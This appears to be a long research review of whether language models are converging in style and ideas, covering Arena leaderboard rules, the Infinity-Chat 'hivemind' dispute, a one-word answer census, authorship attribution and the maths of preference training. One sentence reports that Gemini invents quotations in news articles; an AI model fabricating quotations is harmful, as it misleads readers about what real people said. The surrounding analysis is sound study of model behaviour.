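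Neither Singh and colleagues' experiment nor Arena's reply measured diversity. The third copy performed as well as Llama, but two models can win equally often with very different answers. The researchers could have collected several answers to each request from all three copies to see whether arena data reduced within-model diversity. To test for a fall in between-model diversity, they would have needed to train at least two different base models on the same arena data and check whether their answers became more alike.

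### What changed in the rules

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a small number of private variants at a time, such as three. LMArena adopted neither proposal, but it promised to be clearer about which models it had retired, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* committed it to releasing all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025. Since 18 September 2025, according to Arena's changelog, the leaderboard has also marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after its release. This makes a lucky score less useful, but a company can still gain from picking the variant that voters really prefer.

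By 30 April 2026, Arena's rules had closed the loophole Meta had used. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* allows a company to list a model before its general release only if the company confirms in writing that the public will get the identical model and publicly promises to release it within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can retest it. Companies may still test several variants in private, see the results and withdraw a model.

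That version of the rules also let a developer choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. A company could therefore give a model a different style for the arena without retraining it. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits the sentence about system prompts. Both versions say that Arena shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models.

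The stricter rules make the ranking more reliable, but they may also increase its influence on what people read. In 2025, Meta could win votes with one version and release another, so people who downloaded Maverick did not get the style that voters had preferred. A company that wants a high rating today has to release the model that earned it, so companies that tune for votes will pass more of that tuning on to their users.

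### A shared direction and a shared best point

Developers can all tune their models for the same votes without making them more alike. Suppose three companies' models use 2, 6 and 10 bold passages in a typical answer. Each company learns that bold wins votes and adds four. The models now use 6, 10 and 14, so readers see more bold from all three, but the models differ from each other as much as before.

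Now suppose that voters like about eight bold passages and dislike more or fewer, and that each company moves halfway to that number. The models go from 2, 6 and 10 to 5, 7 and 9. The gap between the highest and lowest falls from eight to four, even though the third company removed bold while the others added it. Whether models converge therefore doesn't depend on whether they all move in the same direction.

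Selection among random variants is much closer to the first case. If many companies each test 27 variants from the same range of styles and publish the highest-scoring one, a correlation of 0.3 between formatting and score makes the published models on average 0.6 standard deviations more formatted than the average variant. The spread of formatting among them shrinks by only about 3 percent, whereas with a correlation of 0.9 it would shrink by more than a third. A feature with only a modest influence on votes can thus change the average style of the whole field and leave the differences between companies almost intact.

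Models will converge strongly only if something else draws them together, such as a shared best level of a trait. The French votes suggest such a level for length but not for varied vocabulary. Companies may also aim for different levels because they have different customers. A company that sells a coding assistant has little reason to copy the tone of a model meant for casual chat.

Training on the same votes could also make models more alike. Reward models trained on those votes would learn much the same preferences, and developers who used them in training would reward similar answers, even if their base models differed. Any developer can use the votes that Arena has published. But the data that each company receives privately comes from conversations with its own models, and companies mix it with other material, as Cohere did. How much their training data overlaps is unknown.

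Developers may also copy one another directly. LMArena's 2025 rules allowed it to give a developer data from its own model's battles, with the rival's name hidden. If that data includes the rival's answers, a developer who trains a model to imitate the winning answers will sometimes train it to imitate a competitor. This could spread particular phrases and ideas as well as frequent bold text, and it would work even for features with no best point.

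## The Infinity-Chat study and the dispute over its evidence

If similar training makes models more alike, different models should give similar answers even to requests that have many good answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real users' requests and concluded that models repeat both themselves and one another. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed many of the same answers and found a much smaller effect. The two papers mostly agree on the measurements but disagree about what to compare them with.

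### Real requests with many good answers

Jiang and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They selected 37,426 short English requests and had GPT-4o pick out those that allow several valid answers. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, has 26,070 open-ended requests. About 58 percent ask for creative content and 15 percent for brainstorming.

For the main experiment, the researchers gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They sampled words at random in proportion to their probability, excluding only the least likely ones, so the answers could vary. They then used an OpenAI embedding model to measure the cosine similarity between answers.

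The answers varied little. In 79 percent of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from two different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in China and the United States, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page, but Alibaba makes both models, so that match is weak evidence of convergence between companies.

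The researchers also took the 50 most similar answers to each request from the 1,250 that 25 models had written. On average, these 50 came from about eight models. If every model wrote only like itself, they would all come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the number to expect at the opposite extreme, where a model's identity makes no difference to its answers. A random draw of 50 answers misses any given model with a probability of about 0.125, so it should include 25 × 0.875 ≈ 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, which suggests that the models' answers overlap but remain somewhat distinctive. Nobody knows how many writers the 50 most similar answers would come from if 25 people had written them independently.

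### Scoring answers that people disagree about

Infinity-Chat also includes 31,250 human judgments. For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers, and 25 people compared the answers in each of ten pairs. They often disagreed. Jiang and colleagues compared these judgments with scores from six reward models, four LLM judges and 56 language models, the last of which scored each answer by how predictable it was. All three kinds of score tracked the average human rating less well when people disagreed about an answer, or when the answers were about equally good.

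Errors in reward models could connect preference training to homogenization. Suppose people like a river metaphor and a thief metaphor equally on average, but a reward model scores the river slightly higher. Training with that reward model will favor the river every time. If several developers' reward models make the same error, their models will all move toward the river. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the errors favor familiar answers or whether different reward models share them.

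Part of the drop would also occur with a good scoring method, because when all the answers in a group have nearly the same average rating, the remaining differences are mostly noise. The same may be true of disputed answers if their average ratings cluster in the middle of the scale. The result therefore shows that these scores are a poor guide to choosing among answers of similar quality, but it overstates how poorly they reflect people's tastes.

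### One river and a long tail

For the best-known result in *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted 1,250 answers in two dimensions and described two clusters, a larger one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this description on 2,150 answers from 43 open-weight models, which the original researchers had shared with them. They had the language model Claude Fable 5 read each answer and list everything the answer compared time to. The river appears in 90.2 percent of the answers, a thief in 4.5 percent, and weaving in 3.3 percent. The answers have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, with no sizable second cluster. To check the labels, another copy of Claude labeled 100 of the answers without seeing the first copy's list, and its main label matched one of the first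 copy's labels for 96 of them. Two copies of one model may make the same mistakes, though a river metaphor is hard to mislabel.

The plot was misleading because it reduced hundreds of dimensions to two. For the 43 models' answers, those two dimensions capture only about 18 percent of the variation. With standard settings, three clustering methods found four, five and 42 clusters, so the number depends heavily on the method. The labels are better evidence because anyone can check them against the text. However, the original plot covered a different set of 25 models, and those models may have used the weaver more often.

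If anything, the correction makes the models look more alike. When 90.2 percent of answers use the river, two answers picked at random will both use it about 81 percent of the time (0.902² ≈ 0.81). With two equal clusters, they would match only half the time. Many of the rarer comparisons also come from a single model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which tends to brainstorm long lists. Of the 144 different comparisons in the data, 66 appear only in its answers.

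Newer models are only slightly more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 80.5 percent included the river metaphor. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, the share was 85.1 percent. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that the river also appears before preference optimization, in answers from models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no later stage.

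But metaphors about time are unusually uniform, so a reader who knows only the river example will overestimate how often models agree. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked for metaphors about 11 other topics and had Claude sort samples of 100 answers by their main idea. The most common idea accounted for 68 percent of the answers about time and 72 percent of those about change, but only 41 percent for love, 24 percent for food and 23 percent for nature.

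### A river, a thief and an invented religion

The larger dispute is about the null baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity of answers to the same request with that of answers to different requests, such as a metaphor about time and a blurb for an invented religion. These pairs share no topic, vocabulary or format, and their similarity is typically about 0.11. Any two people's answers to the same request would score far higher.

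"Time is a river that carries us all away" and "Time is a thief that steals our best hours" express different ideas, but an embedding model will place them close together because both are short English sentences about time and loss, built in the same way. A similarity of 0.75 would look very high next to 0.11, but it wouldn't show that the two writers had the same idea.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how similar such pairs usually are. For 15 requests, they had Claude label the main idea of each answer and compared answers with different labels. For 50 requests, they grouped answers by their embeddings and compared answers from different groups. The table shows how the result depends on the baseline.

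| Pairs compared | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different groups (embeddings) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* | – | 61% |

The 61 percent is about a thousand times the rate for different requests, but only 3.1 times the rate for different ideas and 1.9 times the rate for different groups. Much of the similarity in the original comparison therefore arises because the answers respond to the same request, though nobody can say whether most of it does without human answers to compare. The remaining similarity is still substantial, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that it is real. The 61 percent comes from a run in which the original researchers had tried to make the answers more varied, so the usual figure is probably at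 least as high.

The stricter baseline could lead to either an overestimate or an underestimate of how much models' answers converge. It leaves out every pair of answers with the same idea, but people repeat ideas too, and have compared time to a river since antiquity, so some of the remaining effect may be ordinary human agreement. The baseline also consists entirely of models' answers. If models share a typical length and tone, even their different ideas will look similar, which raises the baseline and hides some of the sameness. Only human answers to the same requests could separate these effects.

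### How well embeddings match readers' judgments

Both groups rely heavily on embeddings, which are a rough guide to whether two answers express the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues report that when one pair of answers shares an idea and another pair doesn't, the pair that shares an idea has the higher cosine similarity about 73 percent of the time. Guessing would pick the right pair 50 percent of the time.

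Human ratings confirm that embedding similarity is an imperfect measure of how alike two answers are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated 90 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with their ratings of similarity in meaning, but not reliably with their ratings of similarity in form. Matching the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation for meaning to 0.61. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters scored its overall similarity at only 2 out of 5. Jain and colleagues had found a much closer match between embeddings and human judgments, at about 0.8, perhaps because their tasks included factual questions, where it is easier to tell whether two answers differ.

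Qiu and colleagues also compared 18 models on 279 requests from Infinity-Chat, measuring distance as one minus embedding similarity. Two answers to the same request were on average 0.10 apart when they came from the same model and 0.18 apart when they came from different models. The shared topic can't explain this difference, since it is the same in both comparisons. Switching models adds some variety, though not much by this measure. It adds more variety in wording, particularly in how answers open and close.

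The models also differed sharply in how often they used headers and bold text, even though voters on Compar:IA tend to prefer answers with both. These differences should be small if shared preferences were pushing every model toward one format. But most of the 18 models are fairly small, and their developers may not be trying to climb an arena ranking. At least for these models, general content has converged more than formatting, the feature most clearly linked to votes.

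### Asking for a different metaphor

Jiang and colleagues also tried to make the answers more varied without retraining the models. They used min-p sampling, which lets a model choose from more words when no single word stands out as likely. Very close repetition became less common, but 81 percent of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7. The researchers concluded that developers need to solve the problem in training rather than leave it to users.

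Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method, min-p, shows little about others, especially since human evaluations have not shown that min-p increases diversity. *Artificial Hivemind* also tests no changes to training. To see whether an easier remedy works, Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor in five ways and tried each version on 12 topics with 15 models. One version told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Another told it to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then take a different approach.

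All five versions increased the diversity of the embeddings. One measure, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in. With the poet instruction, it rose from 17 to 29 for a typical model's answers and from 44 to 120 for all models' answers combined. These answers were about a quarter shorter than the originals, so extra length can't explain the increase.

The number of distinct ideas rose much less. By Claude's labels, the effective number of ideas per topic was 3.3 for the plain request and 4.0 for the poet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48 to 34 percent of the answers that Claude could classify, but the share it couldn't classify rose from 20 percent to about 40 percent or more. Some of those answers may contain original ideas, since the method counted an idea only if at least ten answers in a sample of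 100 expressed it. Others may express familiar ideas in stranger words. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, and it didn't test the quality of the answers.

Rewording the prompt also did little to move the models apart. Schaeffer and colleagues averaged each model's embeddings and measured how far apart the averages were. Four of the five versions, including the poet, reduced that distance by 3 to 12 percent, although the averages varied in more directions. A user who asks for startling images will thus get more variety from one model, but may gain little by asking several.

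Jiang and colleagues still have a point, because someone who asks for a metaphor without extra instructions will probably get the river. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that a company can add such instructions to its system prompt, so users don't have to. That is cheaper than retraining, but a company that competes for votes would also need to know whether voters like the more unusual answers.

### The missing human answers

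The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Within-model similarity averaged 0.805 for the newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, close to the original result. Both groups find that the river metaphor dominates, and neither claims to know what caused the similarity. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that embeddings may miss some kinds of creative variation, and that dividing the responses into river and weaver metaphors may be too simple.

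Neither group has a set of human answers to the Infinity-Chat requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource answers to three of them, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, avoided this problem by using OpenAssistant2, an existing collection of conversations written by volunteers. They chose 390 open-ended requests in 13 languages, most with about three human answers, and gave the requests to 23 open-weight models. They measured similarity with the same OpenAI embedding model that Jiang and colleagues had used. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people.

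The models' answers were thus more alike than people's, by 0.093. Measured against the baseline of 0.11 for unrelated requests instead, the margin would have been about 0.64. This pattern held in 12 of the 13 languages, but in Basque, people's answers were more alike than those of different models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar finding by Wenger and Kenett, that models' answers to standard creativity tests resemble one another more than people's do.

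Answers from one model are even more alike, exceeding the similarity of different people's answers by 0.200. One person would also repeat themselves, but Davey and colleagues defend comparing many answers from one model with answers from several people. They argue that most people hear from many other people but consult the same model. The comparison is therefore a reasonable measure of what a society might lose if everyone asked one assistant, but a poor measure of whether the assistant is less inventive than any one person.

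The margin for answers from different models is less certain than the margin for answers from the same model. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, and length can affect similarity. When the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters, the same-model margin barely changed, but they didn't run this check on answers from different models. The smallest models also wrote incoherent text in some languages, which made their answers look more varied than they were.

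Human answers to the Infinity-Chat requests, written under similar length instructions by people who demonstrably worked without a model, would show how many people choose the river metaphor. If 85 percent do, models that use it 90 percent of the time mostly reflect a common human habit. If 30 percent do, the models have made one popular metaphor three times as common and displaced most of the others. Researchers could also check whether the rare metaphors in people's answers appear among the models' less common answers.

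## One-word answers from 105 models, and the trend across releases

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used one-word answers to compare 105 models from more than twenty developers. These answers can be compared without embeddings, by checking whether the words match.

### How the census works

Each of Parikh's 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", names a category with many acceptable answers and includes the instruction "Reply with one word only." Every model answered each prompt eight times in separate conversations, and a program counted exact matches. The October 2026 version extends an earlier census of 44 models and 31 prompts.

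"Oak" makes up 95 percent of the tree answers. When models could pick any word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity". One answer accounts for at least 80 percent of responses in 28 of the 96 categories, and in the median category the top answer accounts for 58 percent. The 87 models from major companies agree at least as much as the full group, so small or unusual models don't explain the agreement.

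Parikh checked the answers against word-frequency data and found that a word's frequency in English doesn't explain which answer models give most often. "Serendipity" is a rare word. "Orange" is far more common than "mango", yet only 3 of 828 fruit answers are "orange", while "mango" is the usual alternative to "apple". The wording of the prompt does matter. Models asked for a gemstone split mainly among diamond, sapphire, ruby and emerald, but when Parikh asked 44 of them for "a precious stone", 88 percent of the answers were "diamond".

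Parikh scores a model by the average surprisal of its answers, using probabilities estimated from the other models' answers. Suppose a model says "serendipity" in four of its eight runs. All the models together gave 816 usable answers to that prompt, 372 of them "serendipity", so the others said it 368 times in 808. Parikh adds one to the count of each of the 122 different words, so that a word nobody else used doesn't get a probability of zero. The probability of "serendipity" is then (368 + 1)/(808 + 122) ≈ 0.40, and its surprisal is −log₂ 0.40 ≈ 1.3 bits. A word that no other model gave would score about 9.9 bits. The model's overall score is the average across all categories, and a low score means it usually answers as the others do.

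### Models compared with people

Twenty of the categories in Parikh's census match ones in the norms that Van Overschelde and colleagues published in 2004, which record the member of each category that American undergraduates named first. The models' answers are more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20. On average, the top answer accounts for 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students'. For trees, only 31 percent of the students named the oak first.

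The two exceptions are occupations, which is practically a tie, and countries, where 66 percent of the students named the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest across Japan, France, Canada and others. The students agreed because they all lived in the same place, a reason that doesn't apply to models.

Eight answers per model mix diversity within models with diversity between them, so Parikh also gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with complete human data, each group's top answer received 75 percent of the models' votes and 34 percent of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students. The two groups had the same top answer in only five of the 14 categories, so the models' agreement is not just an exaggeration of the human favorite. But 92 percent of the models' votes went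 to an answer that at least one student had given.

The students listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave only one. The shared categories also tend to have stronger favorites than the rest of the census. On the other hand, undergraduates in one country are a fairly uniform group, and a broader sample would probably have given more varied answers. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but a difference as large as 2.2 against 8.9 is unlikely to come from the procedure alone. It also fits Wenger and Kenett's (2025) creativity-test finding in *We're Different, We're the Same*, which held even after they controlled for the structure of the answers.

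### Mustard after ketchup

Models that don't give the most common answer mostly give the same alternative. Mustard makes up 91 percent of the condiment answers other than ketchup, Tesla 95 percent of the inventors other than Edison, and broccoli 83 percent of the vegetables other than carrots. Someone who gets ketchup from one assistant and tries a second for a different answer will therefore probably get ketchup again or mustard.

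Asking for something unusual makes models' answers only a little more varied. In the earlier census, 44 models gave four different answers to "Name a fruit" and 12 to "Name an unusual fruit", but durian made up 44 percent of the answers to the second prompt and rambutan 34 percent. Similarly, when Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling metaphors, the wording varied more but there were few additional ideas.

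### The most and least conformist models

Claude Opus 4.5 is the most conformist model, with an average surprisal of 1.00 bit, so its answers typically have a probability of about one half among the other models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.6 Flash come next. The least conformist models are Microsoft's small model Phi-4, with 5.30 bits, and Hermes 4 70B, with 3.68. In general, the assistants that major companies have trained most heavily after pretraining conform most, and models with little such training, or with training for role-play, conform least.

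Some of the divergent models have unusual preferences, while others answer more randomly. Parikh repeated the census with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Only 58 of the 105 models' services applied the setting. Among those that did, WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94 and went from fifth most divergent to most conformist. Phi-4 was still the most divergent, at 3.32 bits. A major company's model can also have a stable preference. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs.

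Companies' default settings also affect how conventional a model's answers are. For 25 models that can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning, the average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 bits with reasoning off. A company that turns reasoning on to improve answers to hard questions may therefore also get more conventional answers to easy ones.

### Later releases of the same models

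Parikh ordered the releases of six major companies by date to see whether each company's models had become more conformist. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models had. Claude models also became more conformist over their first nine releases, but Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 were less so, scoring between 1.67 and 1.98 bits, compared with 1.00 to 1.21 for Opus 4.5 through 4.8. But Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 scored between 1.19 and 1.35, close to the earlier range.

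Across all six companies, the trend disappears once small models are separated from large ones. The correlation between release order and surprisal is then −0.12, indistinguishable from zero. Without Claude it is −0.40, but Parikh chose to leave Claude out after seeing the data, so that figure is weak evidence. The ranking hardly changed when Parikh used equal numbers of models from three periods, so old models don't seem to look unusual merely because recent models dominate the pool.

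DeepSeek's V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits, V3.2 scored 3.23, and the two V4 models fell back to between 1.8 and 1.9. V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model, so DeepSeek doubled the score through later training, mostly by making the answers more random. Conformity therefore depends partly on choices that a developer can reverse.

### Three years of longer answers

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) looked for a trend in longer answers from 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models answered 100 everyday requests from Infinity-Chat and took the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for original uses of a common object such as a shoe, with ten objects.

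The researchers sorted the models into nine consecutive release periods and compared each model only with models from other companies in the same period. They used embeddings to measure the distance between answers. On the creativity test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the everyday requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To keep companies with many models from dominating, the researchers drew one model per company in each period, fitted a straight line to the distances, and repeated this 1,000 times. The line sloped downward every time for both the creativity test and the everyday requests.

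That consistency shows that the result doesn't depend on which model represents each company, but the same decline might not appear with other objects or another way of measuring distance. The early periods contain few models and influence the slope most. For the creativity test, the researchers embedded each list of uses as one text, so the distance might fall partly because newer models lay out their lists in the same way. The decline on that test is large enough to take seriously, but it is slight for everyday requests.

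Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open-weight models, with one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. They found a similar decline, with the distance between different models' embeddings falling by 10 percent. But most of their other measures moved the opposite way, which is a reason to doubt what the decline means. In the table, a minus sign means models became more alike.

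| Feature | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whole answer, by embedding | −10.0% |
| Meaning, matched sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Answer length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Opening phrases | +85.1% |
| Closing phrases | +169.0% |

Different models' answers became less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed reliably. Sentence matching had agreed better with human judgments of meaning than whole-answer embeddings did, so the rise in differences between models on that measure challenges the claim that their ideas are converging. But each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed. A user who stays with one assistant may therefore get less variety than before, even if switching assistants now makes more of a difference. These are mostly small models from five families, though,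 and the larger commercial ones may have developed differently.

### Recognizable styles

Texts written by the largest companies' models are easy to trace to the company, which should be hard if models were becoming interchangeable. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked five models to name the developer behind each text, without a list of candidates. The best three were right for about 98 percent or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

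The models' explanations describe consistent habits. GPT hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence and often uses aphorisms. Claude treats opposing views charitably, ends quietly and puts spaces around its dashes. Gemini uses many adjectives and stock phrases, and invents quotations in news articles.

Earlier work used trained classifiers. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one that told five companies' chat models apart with 97.1 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent after another model had rephrased or translated the texts, so the differences are not only in punctuation. Styles do change between versions. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, identified the right model family out of five with 99.7 percent accuracy when their system's training data included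 the versions and kind of text being tested, and 74 percent when both were new.

Two assistants can have recognizably different styles and still express the same ideas, such as comparing time to a river. Even one-word answers can help identify a model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for things like a random number or a favorite color, in four languages. A model typically gave its most common answer 71 percent of the time. Yet by matching each model with the one whose answers were most similar, Bruckner identified its family in 59.5 percent of cases, compared with 18.4 percent by chance.

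Models can also change in the same direction and still differ from one another. *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) compared essays from a 2024 group and a 2026 group of six models each. The main difference in word use was between the groups. The older models wrote in a formal style full of abstract nouns, and most of the newer ones were more direct and argumentative. But within the newer group, contractions such as "don't" ranged from about 1,200 per million words for GPT-5.4 Mini to more than 30,000 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Even without Haiku, the highest rate was about six times the lowest.

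### Why the trend doesn't identify a cause

Some developers' styles are much less distinct, probably because of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In Desai and colleagues' test, the best three models attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. The best one had correctly attributed 93 percent of the earlier Kimi K2.5's texts to Moonshot. All three also identified Claude's dry wit in the new texts far more than in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models, which suggests they weren't just guessing a famous company for releases they didn't recognize. Anthropic has accused both companies of distilling Claude. Ko and colleagues confirmed that distillation can spread style. Their system identified the right teacher for every distilled model they tested.

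Kimi's answers in the census became more conventional over the same releases, from 1.92 bits for K2 to 1.56 for K2.5 and 1.35 for K3. Distillation from Claude could explain this, since several Claude models' answers are among the most conventional, but so could other changes in Moonshot's training. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Shared training data would also produce a trend like the one Patel and colleagues found. Companies train models on many of the same web pages, which increasingly contain text by earlier models, and Parikh's checks on partly trained models suggest that some shared preferences exist before any tuning. Developers also adopt one another's training methods. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't account for distillation, shared data or common techniques. Their data also covers almost no time before Arena, which was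 already collecting votes by May 2023, and includes no comparison group of companies that ignored leaderboards.

If leaderboards were the main cause, models should converge most in the features that voters reward. The evidence from Qiu and colleagues is mixed. Models became more alike in their use of lists, but on Compar:IA lists gave almost no advantage once the formula included other features. French voters' preferences should have narrowed the differences in length, but those differences grew by 31.5 percent. Length was measured in characters, however, so the gap may have grown only because answers in general got longer. It is also hard to see why anyone would vote for "oak" over "maple", unless raters prefer whatever is most familiar.

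Leaderboards could still contribute indirectly. A company that wants to distill a rival's model has reason to choose one with a high rating, so rankings may influence which model's habits spread. The census answers are public, so researchers could check them against arena ratings to see whether models with more conventional answers win more votes than others of the same age and capability. If they do, that wouldn't prove that voters reward conventional answers, because the training that makes answers conventional might also improve other qualities voters like. If they don't win more votes, selecting models for their ratings probably doesn't explain why so many agree on "oak".

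## Where the similarity arises in training, traced in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3

A leaderboard can most easily influence preference optimization, which comes after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If a model already favors "oak" and the river before that stage, changing what voters reward may do little to change those preferences. Outsiders usually can't check when they arose, because most companies release only the finished model. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, also publishes intermediate versions of its Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models, so researchers can measure how similar a model's answers are after each stage.

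### What preference training aims for

Preference training has two goals. The model should give answers that earn a high reward, but it should also stay close to the model it started as, since otherwise it may learn to produce nonsense that happens to score well. For a given request, let p(y) be the probability that the starting model gives the answer y, q(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximize

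average reward − β × KL(q‖p)

KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become less alike. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best q, consider moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such move improves the total, so r(y) − β ln(q(y)/p(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for q(y) gives

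q(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) confirms the result with an identity: any other q scores lower by exactly β times its divergence from this one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, fits a model of the same form, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*.

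Under this formula, the relative odds of two answers change only if their rewards differ. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 50 percent of its answers, to a thief in 30 percent and to a weaver in 20 percent. If all three earn the same reward, the percentages stay the same, whatever the value of β. Ideal preference training would remove bad answers and preserve the variety among good ones.

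### Typicality bias

The result changes if raters have a typicality bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this preference for familiar text to findings in psychology, such as people's tendency to like what they have often seen and to trust what is easy to read. A base model has learned from an enormous amount of text, so they use the probability it gives an answer as a measure of how familiar the answer is. The reward then has two parts:

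r(y) = true quality + α ln p(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Inserting this reward into the optimum adds a factor of e^((α/β) ln p(y)), which equals p(y)^(α/β). Combined with the p(y) already there, it gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". When α is positive, training raises the starting probabilities to a power above one, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely.

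Raising each probability to the power of 3 turns the river's 0.5 into 0.125, the thief's 0.3 into 0.027 and the weaver's 0.2 into 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.160, gives about 78, 17 and 5 percent. The effective number of metaphors falls from 2.8 to 1.9, although all three are equally good. Even a small bias can produce this power. Zephyr, an open chat model, was trained with β set to 0.1, and with that β, an α of 0.2 is enough.

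This kind of narrowing makes each model's outputs less varied, but whether it makes different models more alike depends on where they start. If two models both start out using the three metaphors 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, the chance that they give the same one rises from 38 to 64 percent. If the second model instead starts with the thief at 50 percent and the river at 30, the chance falls from 34 to 27 percent, because each model shifts toward the metaphor it already used most. Typicality bias therefore makes models more alike only where their base models already favor the same answer. They probably often do, since companies train on many of the same web pages.

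The formula also applies to whole answers, not to ideas. Suppose the river metaphor's 50 percent is split among 50 wordings at 1 percent each, and the thief metaphor's 30 percent among three wordings at 10 percent each. After cubing, a thief metaphor is 60 times as likely as a river metaphor. An idea with a few stock phrasings may therefore become the most common, even if another idea was more common before.

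### Evidence that raters prefer the familiar

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings and found that people tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with those from GLM 4.5.

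The bias is clearly above zero, but these numbers don't determine the power. The researchers measured probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If reward depends on the average per token, the power for an answer of T tokens is 1 + α/(βT). With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the power would be 6.7 for a single token but only about 1.06 for 100 tokens. These figures are only illustrative, because helpfulness ratings are also on a different scale from the rewards used in training. Still, they suggest that typicality bias could narrow one-word answers far more than essays.

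Part of α may also reflect good writing, because a clear, grammatical answer is both more probable and more useful than an equally correct but clumsy one. The researchers didn't test arena votes. French voters' preference for varied vocabulary doesn't rule out typicality bias in those votes, because an answer can avoid repeating words and still say what everyone expects.

### Rewards that favor a single answer

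Preference training can narrow a model's answers even without typicality bias. Suppose the weaver metaphor earns a reward just 0.2 higher than the other two. With a β of 0.1, its odds against each of them increase by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its share rises from 20 to 65 percent. With a β of 0.02, the factor is about 22,000 and its share rises to nearly 100 percent.

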